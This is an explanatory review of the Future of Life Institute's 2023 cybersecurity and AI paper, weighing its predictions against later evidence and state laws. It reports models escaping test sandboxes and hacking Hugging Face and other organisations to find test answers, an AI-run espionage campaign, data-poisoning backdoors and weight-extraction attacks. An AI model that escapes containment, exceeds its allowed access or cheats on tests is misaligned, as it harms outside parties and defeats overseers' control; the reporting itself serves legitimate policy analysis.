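# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 paper on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence

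## What is the paper, and how was it received?

*Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, by Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein, is a six-page policy paper that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 10 October 2023. Written for US federal policymakers, it discusses how artificial intelligence makes computer systems easier to attack or becomes a target itself. It describes four dangers and makes six recommendations. Three of the recommendations concern security in the ordinary sense, and the other three would regulate the most capable AI systems in general, for several reasons including cyberattack.

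The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI. It lists the physicist Max Tegmark as its founder and chair. FLI convened an early conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015 and published the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for the field, in 2017. It is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, which the laboratories did not do. The paper was part of FLI's less public work in Washington, where it was trying to turn its concerns about AI into requests that officials could act on.

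Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein wrote the paper. Judging by their FLI staff profiles, neither trained as a security engineer. Chaudhry studied international relations at the London School of Economics and public policy at Harvard, and now leads FLI's work on AI and national security. Klein, who was FLI's director of US policy, has a doctorate in neuroscience and had advised a California State Assembly committee on bills about privacy, cybersecurity and AI.

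The paper appeared in a year when the US government was working on both cybersecurity and AI. In March 2023 the White House issued its National Cybersecurity Strategy, which warned about AI systems that "can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators". The Implementation Plan followed in July. It turned the strategy into tasks for federal agencies and, according to Chaudhry and Klein, did not mention AI at all. In the Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding a series of AI Insight Forums at which senators heard from outside experts, and Tegmark spoke at the one on 24 October. Other institutes were working on the same theme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which came out three days after the paper, proposed that AI developers borrow the layered defences long used in computer security.

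### Basic concepts

An attacker can get into a computer system through its software or through its users. All large programs contain flaws, and when the maker learns of one, it issues a fix called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. In phishing, the attacker tries to obtain a password or other information by sending a message that seems to come from a trusted sender. Spear phishing targets one chosen person, and the attacker uses knowledge of that person to make the message convincing. Attacks are most serious when they hit critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency for cyber defence in the United States.

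AI systems give attackers new targets. A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. "That's the entire neural network," as Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, put it in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A thief saves the cost of training and can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Another attack, data poisoning, happens during training. Someone who can tamper with the training data of an intrusion detector, for instance, may be able to train it to miss a certain kind of intrusion. To find such weaknesses before attackers do, developers use red-teaming, in which people attack the system with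 permission.

Chaudhry and Klein use "advanced AI systems" to mean the most capable ones, but never define them by computing power or ability. Later laws and orders usually refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and their drafters have had to set thresholds because a legal duty must apply to specific parties.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from law. Know Your Customer rules, which originated in banking, require a firm to check who a customer is before serving them. Licensing requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model. Strict liability requires a developer to pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, which would free it from paying under the more usual rule of negligence.

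### The four dangers and six recommendations

A cover and a page about FLI take up two of the six pages. In the remaining four, Chaudhry and Klein begin with the dangers:

1. AI lets less skilled attackers strike critical infrastructure, and strike it more often, with consequences such as a power cut across a whole city.
2. Language models could produce spear-phishing messages good enough to deceive or blackmail people in high positions, including the leaders of rival states.
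3. Hostile states or criminals could steal the weights of the most advanced models from the laboratories that develop them.
4. AI that organisations install for their own cyber defence could miss intrusions after data poisoning, or counter-attack further than its operators intended.

The institute recommends minimum cybersecurity requirements for developers of advanced AI, covering the number of security staff, red-team tests and outside evaluations. It wants the government's cyber strategies and response plans to deal explicitly with attacks that use AI. It also calls for minimum standards that AI must meet before anyone uses it for cybersecurity in critical industries, and for binding standards to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks.

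The more general recommendations go further. Developers would have to register large training runs with the government and know their customers. Before deploying an advanced AI system, they would need a licence, which they could get only after an independent audit. They would be strictly liable for any harm their system caused or facilitated.

The paper's recommendations only loosely match the dangers it describes. One recommendation addresses stolen weights, another addresses unreliable defensive AI, and parts of two address infrastructure. None specifically addresses the manipulation of leaders, so any protection there would come incidentally from licensing and customer checks.

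The evidence is thin too. Only two of the paper's six footnotes support its account of the dangers, and both are for its opening claim, that AI can help people write more harmful malware. One cites a 2021 review article on AI and cyber threats in industry, the other a May 2023 *Washington Post* article. The other four accompany the recommendations and cite government documents. Chaudhry and Klein cite no source for the effectiveness of language models in phishing, or for their statement that several AI systems had "already demonstrated some success" in exploiting weaknesses in infrastructure. A reader cannot tell which systems they meant or who had tested them.

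The weakest point is a straw poll. Chaudhry and Klein write that a majority of "top cybersecurity experts" in the poll expressed concern that the leading AI laboratories were ill-equipped to protect their technology from cyberattack. They provide no footnote or link and do not give the date, the question, the number of participants or any of their names. A web search does not find the poll. It may have been a show of hands at a meeting, but that is a guess. The concern may have been well founded, but readers cannot check the poll offered in support of it.

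### FLI's later use of the paper

FLI gave the paper little publicity. Its monthly newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, went to more than 41,000 subscribers at the end of October 2023 and mentioned the paper in one sentence, to mark Cybersecurity Awareness Month. The same issue gave a whole section to an open letter, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, that called for federal licensing of AI, which was also one of the paper's six recommendations.

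The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents the paper as a brief on its web page *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023), where it also directs readers to its work on nuclear and biological weapons. Chaudhry and Klein wrote companion briefs on these subjects, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (14 November 2023) and *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (27 February 2024). FLI explains the grouping in *AI Convergence*, where it argues that policy experts have tended to study each dangerous technology by itself, while AI can amplify the risks of all of them. Cyberattacks are the clearest example, since they appear in both companion briefs, in the first as a threat to nuclear command systems and in the second as a way into laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

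The brief on chemical and biological weapons is also much better documented than the cybersecurity paper, which includes no experiments. The brief has at least twenty footnotes and is based on trials. In one, a company's drug-discovery software identified 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. In another, students without a technical background used language models to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

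FLI made the fullest use of the paper in a submission to CISA, which had asked for comments on "secure by design" software. Under this principle, software makers should take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), dated 19 February, lists Chaudhry as the contact and repeats long passages of the paper almost word for word. It keeps the paper's note numbers 4, 5 and 6 beside two executive orders and a federal security framework, but its own notes with those numbers cite an academic review, a newspaper article and a threat assessment. FLI even thanked CISA for a different consultation, about models whose weights are openly available.

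FLI's changes are more telling. It left out the manipulation of leaders, perhaps because the consultation was about software rather than the deception of officials. It also left out the minimum security requirements for AI developers, which is harder to explain. These were the most concrete means of protecting models from theft, yet FLI still listed the theft of weights among the dangers and made protecting models from theft the first of the four principles it put to CISA. FLI replaced the straw poll with a statement that "several top cybersecurity experts" had expressed concerns, a smaller claim but still one without a source. It did cite a source this time for attacks on infrastructure, the Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment for 2024.

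FLI's submission to CISA changed the paper's demands on the government in two ways. The paper calls for minimum standards for AI in infrastructure, while the submission asks for guidance on such standards, which is closer to CISA's usual work (though a few lines later it still calls the standards "binding"). The paper had also recommended registration of training runs, licensing and strict liability to the federal government as a whole, but the submission introduces these measures with the words "we recommend that CISA". This was a lot to ask of one agency, since only a legislature or the courts can change the law on who pays for harm. FLI seems to have seen the difficulty with licensing, where it added that CISA might only "support the establishment" of a regime.

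FLI also included a technical scheme for provably safe AI from a September 2023 paper by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The scheme would replace testing, which can only sample what a system does, with mathematical proof. Developers would write a formal specification of what the system may do, and each piece of software would carry a proof that it will comply when run. Machine learning would help to find proofs too complex for people to find. Special chips would run only code that complied. "Provable contracts" would extend the same check to physical actions, so that a drone, for example, could act only after secure hardware had confirmed that the action complied. A further layer of rules would govern how anyone could create or change those contracts.

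FLI described this research as proof of concept that securing AI by design is technically feasible. That description is generous, because the submission contains no example of an AI system built this way. A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. It is fairly clear how to specify that a program never reads another program's memory, but much less clear how to specify formally that a general-purpose model will never help with a cyberattack, since a defender testing his own network can make the same request as an attacker. FLI partly admitted this difficulty when it asked CISA to help standardise the terms developers could use to write such specifications.

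### Reception outside FLI

There is no sign that anyone outside FLI read the paper. Searches of the web and of preprints by title, author and topic found no press reports and only one citation, in the brief on nuclear weapons, where Chaudhry and Klein cite their own work. Officials and congressional staff may still have read it, since short briefs often circulate in meetings and leave no public record.

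Chaudhry seems to have moved on to better sources. In July 2025 FLI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, gathered about fifty experts in Washington to discuss AI and cyber risk. FLI funded the meeting, and Chaudhry wrote one of the three background papers. None of the 56 footnotes in the Federation's report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), cites the 2023 paper. Chaudhry relied on a 2024 study by the research institute RAND for the theft of model weights.

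Twenty days after the paper, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers to report to the government on the training of certain powerful models, as DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) explains. Chaudhry and Klein had recommended something similar, but the timing does not show that they influenced the order. An order of that breadth takes months to draft, and others had also proposed such duties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, for example, had put forward a licensing regime for AI in September.

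A report on the same subject did get attention a few months later. *Envisioning Cyber Futures with A.I.*, published by the Aspen Institute on 9 January 2024, came from a working group the institute assembled, with members from Microsoft, Amazon, Verizon, CISA and the FBI. The group wrote two scenarios, a "good place" where AI mainly helps defenders and a "bad place" where it mainly helps attackers, and worked back from them to advice for organisations that use AI tools. Much of the advice is simple, such as keeping better logs, putting rules about AI into contracts, and declining tools that serve no purpose. The trade publication Nextgov covered the report in *Think tank report envisions a cyber 'good place' for AI*. The membership list and a press release probably helped it get coverage.

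The Aspen group and FLI largely agreed on how AI would help attackers. In the "bad place", as in FLI's paper, AI lets people with less skill commit crimes, and criminals use it to write spear-phishing messages for individual victims. But the Aspen group presented all this as a possible future. It described the most dramatic threats and benefits of AI as "still hypothetical", and wrote of cybersecurity that "we just don't know how attackers or defenders will use these technologies". Chaudhry and Klein had written that part of this had already happened, but cited no source. The Aspen group's caution deserved some weight in January 2024, since its members included the head of the FBI's cyber division.

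## Which dangers did the paper describe, and what has happened since?

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Much critical infrastructure now runs over computer networks, so attackers can reach it remotely. Because AI supplies some of the skill an attack requires, Chaudhry and Klein expected new attackers, especially non-state groups. Operators also need time to patch a flaw after someone has exploited it, so the damage could last. Chaudhry and Klein also predicted, again without citing a source, that "autonomously-initiated hacking" would emerge "in the near-term" as AI systems began to set their own subtasks.

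On 17 July 2025, almost two years after the paper, FLI and the Federation of American Scientists brought experts together at the National Press Club in Washington for panels on the current state of AI and cybersecurity, large-scale risks and protecting model weights. The Federation reports that participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was "incremental, not transformative". Attackers had little economic reason to change because phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws still worked, and one participant remarked that criminals make plenty of money without AI. This reassuring finding deserves some trust because FLI, which paid for the meeting, had itself warned of these dangers. But the Federation's report gives no vote counts and doesn't say who made which remarks, so there may have been a good deal of dissent.

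The finding was soon outdated. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each escalation. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, clearly a small minority of the targets, but did not give a number precise enough to calculate a success rate. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

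The campaign shows that AI can save attackers labour. It is weaker evidence that AI enables unskilled people to carry out attacks, because Anthropic describes this group as well resourced and professional. The attackers sought information. Chemical manufacturers were among the targets, but Anthropic mentions no attempt to shut anything down.

Better evidence on skill came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack program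 the next morning. An earlier Claude model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of equipment that controls physical plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part. A newer version of the model completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of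 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

No one was defending these test networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The results are therefore of little use for predicting attacks on a well-guarded bank, but they may be more relevant to a small water company with old software and no security staff, the sort of target that worried Chaudhry and Klein.

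Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but the similar performance makes the danger to infrastructure greater, because an ability is harder to contain when several companies' models have it.

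The forecast of autonomous hacking came true by accident in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and described, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so such cases were rare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing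 formal investigations of both companies.

OpenAI had set its models a hacking task and reduced their tendency to refuse such work, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. They inferred that it might hold the answers and attacked it, whereas people had picked every target in the espionage campaign. Chaudhry and Klein were right about the capability and roughly right about the timing, if "near-term" can mean almost three years. They did not foresee that the first well-documented cases would come from developers' own safety tests. None of these events cut off anyone's power or water.

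### Manipulation of leaders

A language model can collect public information about thousands of people and use it to write each of them a spear-phishing message at little cost. Chaudhry and Klein feared that attackers would send such messages to people in positions important to national security, who might then give up a password or make a harmful decision. Attackers might also use blackmail. In the worst case, they might trick the leader of a rival state into "retaliatory" action for an attack that never happened.

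Chaudhry and Klein wrote that language models had already shown "considerable effectiveness" in phishing. They could have cited an experiment with 112 participants that Fredrik Heiding and colleagues published in August 2023. In it, 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on a link in messages written by GPT-4, compared with 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing messages. Messages that people wrote using a set of psychological rules did much better, at 69 to 79 percent.

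By 2024 the gap had closed. Heiding and another group of colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many in each clicked on a link:

| Who wrote the message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (generic phishing) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone, including research on the target | 54% |
| AI with a human correcting it | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote the message from it. It matched the experts, but the labour it saved mattered more, because spear phishing had always been limited by the hours it takes to study each victim. Still, the groups were small, and people who click on a link do not necessarily hand over a password. In a 2025 test that Heiding ran with the news agency Reuters, about 11 percent of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails written by chatbots. Those emails were not tailored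 to each reader, which may explain the lower rate.

None of the participants was a minister with a security staff, so evidence about leaders has to come from actual cases. In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated, but the impostor still reached foreign ministers by phone with modest means.

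Fraudsters have had more success with companies. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The roundtable's participants expected more fraud of this kind, because defenders would use AI to fix software flaws quickly and attackers would turn to deceiving people, whose weaknesses can't be fixed with an update. AI can also help stop fraud. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank that was testing it stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls.

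These cases support the fear that AI makes impersonation cheap and convincing. There is no known example of a leader being tricked into retaliation by a fake message. That scenario is the hardest to judge, since governments would normally check such a message through other channels before acting.

### Theft of model weights

In his background paper for the roundtable, Chaudhry explained that model weights attract thieves because stealing a leading model costs a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one. Drawing on RAND's study, he wrote that an employee could copy the weights, for money or under pressure. Outsiders could also break into the company's network or its cloud provider, tamper with software the company relies on, or enter the data centre.

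The roundtable shared the concern of the unnamed experts in the paper's straw poll. Participants said that many AI companies had security closer to that of a university or a start-up than to that of an organisation guarding national secrets. Intruders could go unnoticed for a long time, and a company might learn of a break-in only from an outsider. Several participants also considered threats beyond the rivalry between the United States and China, because a country that can already train strong models gains less from stealing one than a group that could never have trained its own.

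This is better support than the straw poll because the Federation of American Scientists gives the date, the place and the number of people present. But it is still opinion, and the Federation does not name any companies or measure anyone's defences.

The best-known losses of model weights were leaks. In March 2023, seven months before the paper, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Chaudhry and Klein did not mention this leak, though it would have shown how little control a developer has once a copy is out. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds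 its models. No one has publicly confirmed a case like the paper's central one, in which a state steals the weights of a leading model. That is only mildly reassuring, since a successful spy would not announce the theft and a company might not notice it.

The accident at OpenAI is also relevant, because the company's models had to get past controls inside its own research network before they reached the internet. OpenAI reported no loss of model weights, but human intruders with similar skills might have looked for them.

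### Unreliable AI in cyber defence

Many security tools learn what normal activity on a network looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it. If such a tool keeps learning from new data, an attacker with limited access to the network can gradually change what it treats as normal. He adds slightly unusual traffic, waits until the tool accepts it, and then adds a little more, so that when he eventually steals something, the tool treats the theft as routine. He can also trigger so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them. Chaudhry and Klein named missed intrusions and false alarms as outcomes but cited no case of either.

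Later experiments suggest that data poisoning is easier than many researchers had assumed. In October 2025 Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model, so an attacker does not have to control a fixed share of the training data. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers did not attempt the subtler task of teaching a security tool to overlook a particular intruder.

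Counter-attacks are a different problem. Attackers usually work through computers they have taken over, which may belong to a hospital or an allied government. A system that strikes back automatically at the apparent source can hit the wrong target within seconds, and a rival state may take the strike for a deliberate act. The Federation's background papers cite the NotPetya malware of 2017, which used no AI but caused an estimated $10 billion of damage and may have spread much further than its makers intended. The accidents of 2026 showed that AI models can also cross boundaries in pursuit of a narrow goal. But those models were taking tests of attack skills, so the accidents are only indirect evidence of how a defensive system would behave.

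Chaudhry and Klein also wrote that attackers could steal the weights of defensive systems "using querying techniques", which means sending a model many inputs and studying its answers. Whether this works depends on the model. Some simple detectors multiply each of *d* measurements by a weight, add the results and a constant, and convert the sum into a probability *p* of an attack. The sum equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. With *d* + 1 well-chosen queries, the attacker can recover all *d* weights and the constant. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial services in 2016.

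Researchers have extracted much less from large language models. In 2024 a team that included Nicholas Carlini, who later helped test Mythos Preview, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is far larger than *h*, an attacker who collects more than *h* sets of scores will find that they are combinations of only *h* independent patterns. This reveals *h*, and the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attack does not reveal the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

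Imitation is easier and more common. The attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model behaves similarly but has entirely different weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chaudhry and Klein's claim holds for simple detectors that reveal their scores, but no one has shown it for a whole large language model. Still, a good imitation of a company's detector may be enough for an intruder, because he can rehearse an attack against it in private until it misses the attack.

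### AI as a defensive tool

Chaudhry and Klein give one sentence to the idea that AI might improve cyber defence before turning to its dangers. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could find and fix flaws this way. Anthropic says that it and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Even in the Hugging Face incident, the company's own AI agents helped its staff detect and stop the intruding models. These agents ran on a Chinese model that Hugging Face hosted itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

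Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its figures. Some delay was expected, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But five months into Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, 0.8% of all the flaws found. Most of the rest had not yet reached a maintainer.

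Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing their software. They concede that attackers could have the advantage at first. That period may be long for infrastructure, since a power company cannot restart its control systems whenever a patch arrives.

The paper was short and set out to describe risks, so it had good reason to leave out a survey of defensive tools. But it also recommended that AI meet minimum standards before anyone uses it to protect critical industries. That rule would also delay tools that find and fix flaws, while attackers would ignore it. Chaudhry and Klein should have weighed this drawback, which would have taken only a few sentences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), written later with FLI funding, does take it into account. It recommends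 restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence.

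## What security measures did the paper ask for, and which exist now?

Parts of all three security recommendations were in place by December 2026, mostly as voluntary guidance. The main binding rules on AI developers come from states, and they require companies to publish and follow security plans that the companies write themselves. Chaudhry and Klein wanted the federal government to set minimum security requirements.

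### Security requirements for AI developers

Chaudhry and Klein wanted the minimum requirements for AI developers to resemble those for high-risk biosafety laboratories and national nuclear laboratories. They wanted these to include "minimum criteria for cybersecurity personnel numbers, red-team tests, and external evaluations". They did not suggest how many staff developers should have, how often they should run the tests, or who should do the evaluations.

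Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles. At level 1, staff can work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and protective cabinets. Level 3, for organisms that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis bacteria, requires a building where air flows inward. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

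Matching precautions to danger carries over well to AI, but the US "select agent" rules would have been a better model for protecting weights than biosafety levels. Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidental infection, and the federal manual that defines them is largely advisory. The select agent rules protect against theft by requiring US laboratories that hold certain pathogens to register, have their staff vetted and allow inspections.

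A thief needs only a small sample of a pathogen or a copy of a model's weights, and the owner may never notice the theft. A nuclear laboratory can count its plutonium to check whether any is missing. Weights are easier to steal than pathogens or plutonium because the thief can be in another country. A laboratory can also keep a virus locked away, while an AI company earns its money by letting the public use its model, so the weights have to be on computers that answer requests from the internet.

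*Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), supplies much of the detail that the 2023 paper lacks. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five tiers and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each tier against a technology company with ordinary defences. They then defined five security levels, one for each tier. A defence against a given method is generally introduced at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method.

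| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, an elite red team |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on data leaving the system |
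| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

One of the 38 methods is to find an extra, less secure copy of the weights. Suppose a researcher copies a model's weights to her laptop to fix a fault and forgets to delete them. At level 1, the company encrypts weights as best it can and logs access, but the copy may well survive. At level 2, the company does not allow weights on laptops and monitors copies across its network. This should prevent the accident but does not cover a dishonest employee. At level 3, the researcher works through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, even if a thief has taken over that software.

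Such a limit helps because a model's weights are much larger than its answers to customers. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second but 11.6 days at one megabyte per second. Sending a thousand people 100 word fragments each per second, at about four bytes per fragment, takes only 0.4 megabytes per second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the method. Some thought it very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

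They disagreed even more about states. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a serious problem for the paper's recommendation, because Chaudhry and Klein worried about theft by hostile states, among others. No minimum standard that a company could meet in 2023 would have stopped a determined state, because that would have required technology that nobody had developed.

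RAND's levels also show that the number of security staff is a poor thing to regulate. They require qualified people to be available at all times and, at the higher levels, experience with state attackers. A company could hire a hundred people without meeting these requirements. Red-teaming and outside review, both included from level 2, are better things to regulate. Chaudhry seems to have come to favor this more detailed approach, since his 2025 background paper on protecting weights relies on RAND's study.

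The 2023 paper referred to "vital design information" and gave weights only as an example. A company's research ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to such ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. RAND suggests, without having measured it, that most leading developers might already follow the practices at the lower levels. Neither RAND study is, or was meant to be, a binding standard.

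#### What state laws require

California was the first state to regulate the security of model weights. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act does not define "unreleased", but the word presumably covers any weights the company has not made public, including those of models it sells access to.

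The California act leaves the level of protection to the company. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore comply by choosing the equivalent of RAND's level 2 and saying so. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025, for example, explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats it covered. The act forbids materially false statements about compliance, but it does not require a company to strengthen a weak defence that it has disclosed honestly.

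New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, it also takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks. Of the three acts, only California's was in force in December 2026.

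Illinois goes further on outside evaluation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to require independent audits. An earlier version of New York's law also required them, but the final version does not. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

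Auditors' access to unredacted documents is particularly useful for security, because all three laws let a company black out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge its defences from the published framework. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, the audit checks companies against their own standards, so a company with a modest plan can pass by carrying it out well.

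There is a reasonable case for this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. RAND's experts also expected advice on AI-specific defences to change quickly. However, many basic defences, such as keeping weights off laptops, change slowly, and a legislature could require them without fixing the rest in law. None of the three state laws requires these basic defences, sets staff numbers or requires red-team tests.

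In December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, which could apply to developers through their contracts. There is no general federal minimum security standard for AI. The Trump administration has told agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

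### AI in national cyber strategies

The second recommendation was that the government's cyber plans explicitly address AI-enabled attacks, since the 2023 Implementation Plan had left AI out. Chaudhry and Klein wanted AI risks included in the Defense Department's cyber strategy, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan and "other relevant plans". They also listed the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force among these plans, though it is an FBI-led group of agencies that coordinates investigations.

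This recommendation was the easiest to satisfy because it only required officials to write about AI. In May 2024 the White House published a second version of the Implementation Plan, along with a report on the country's cybersecurity that listed AI among five trends that had shaped the previous year. President Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order required federal agencies to include flaws in AI software in their normal procedures for tracking and responding to incidents. His AI Action Plan, published a month later, recommended creating a centre where infrastructure operators could share information about AI-related threats, and changing CISA's response procedures to cover AI systems.

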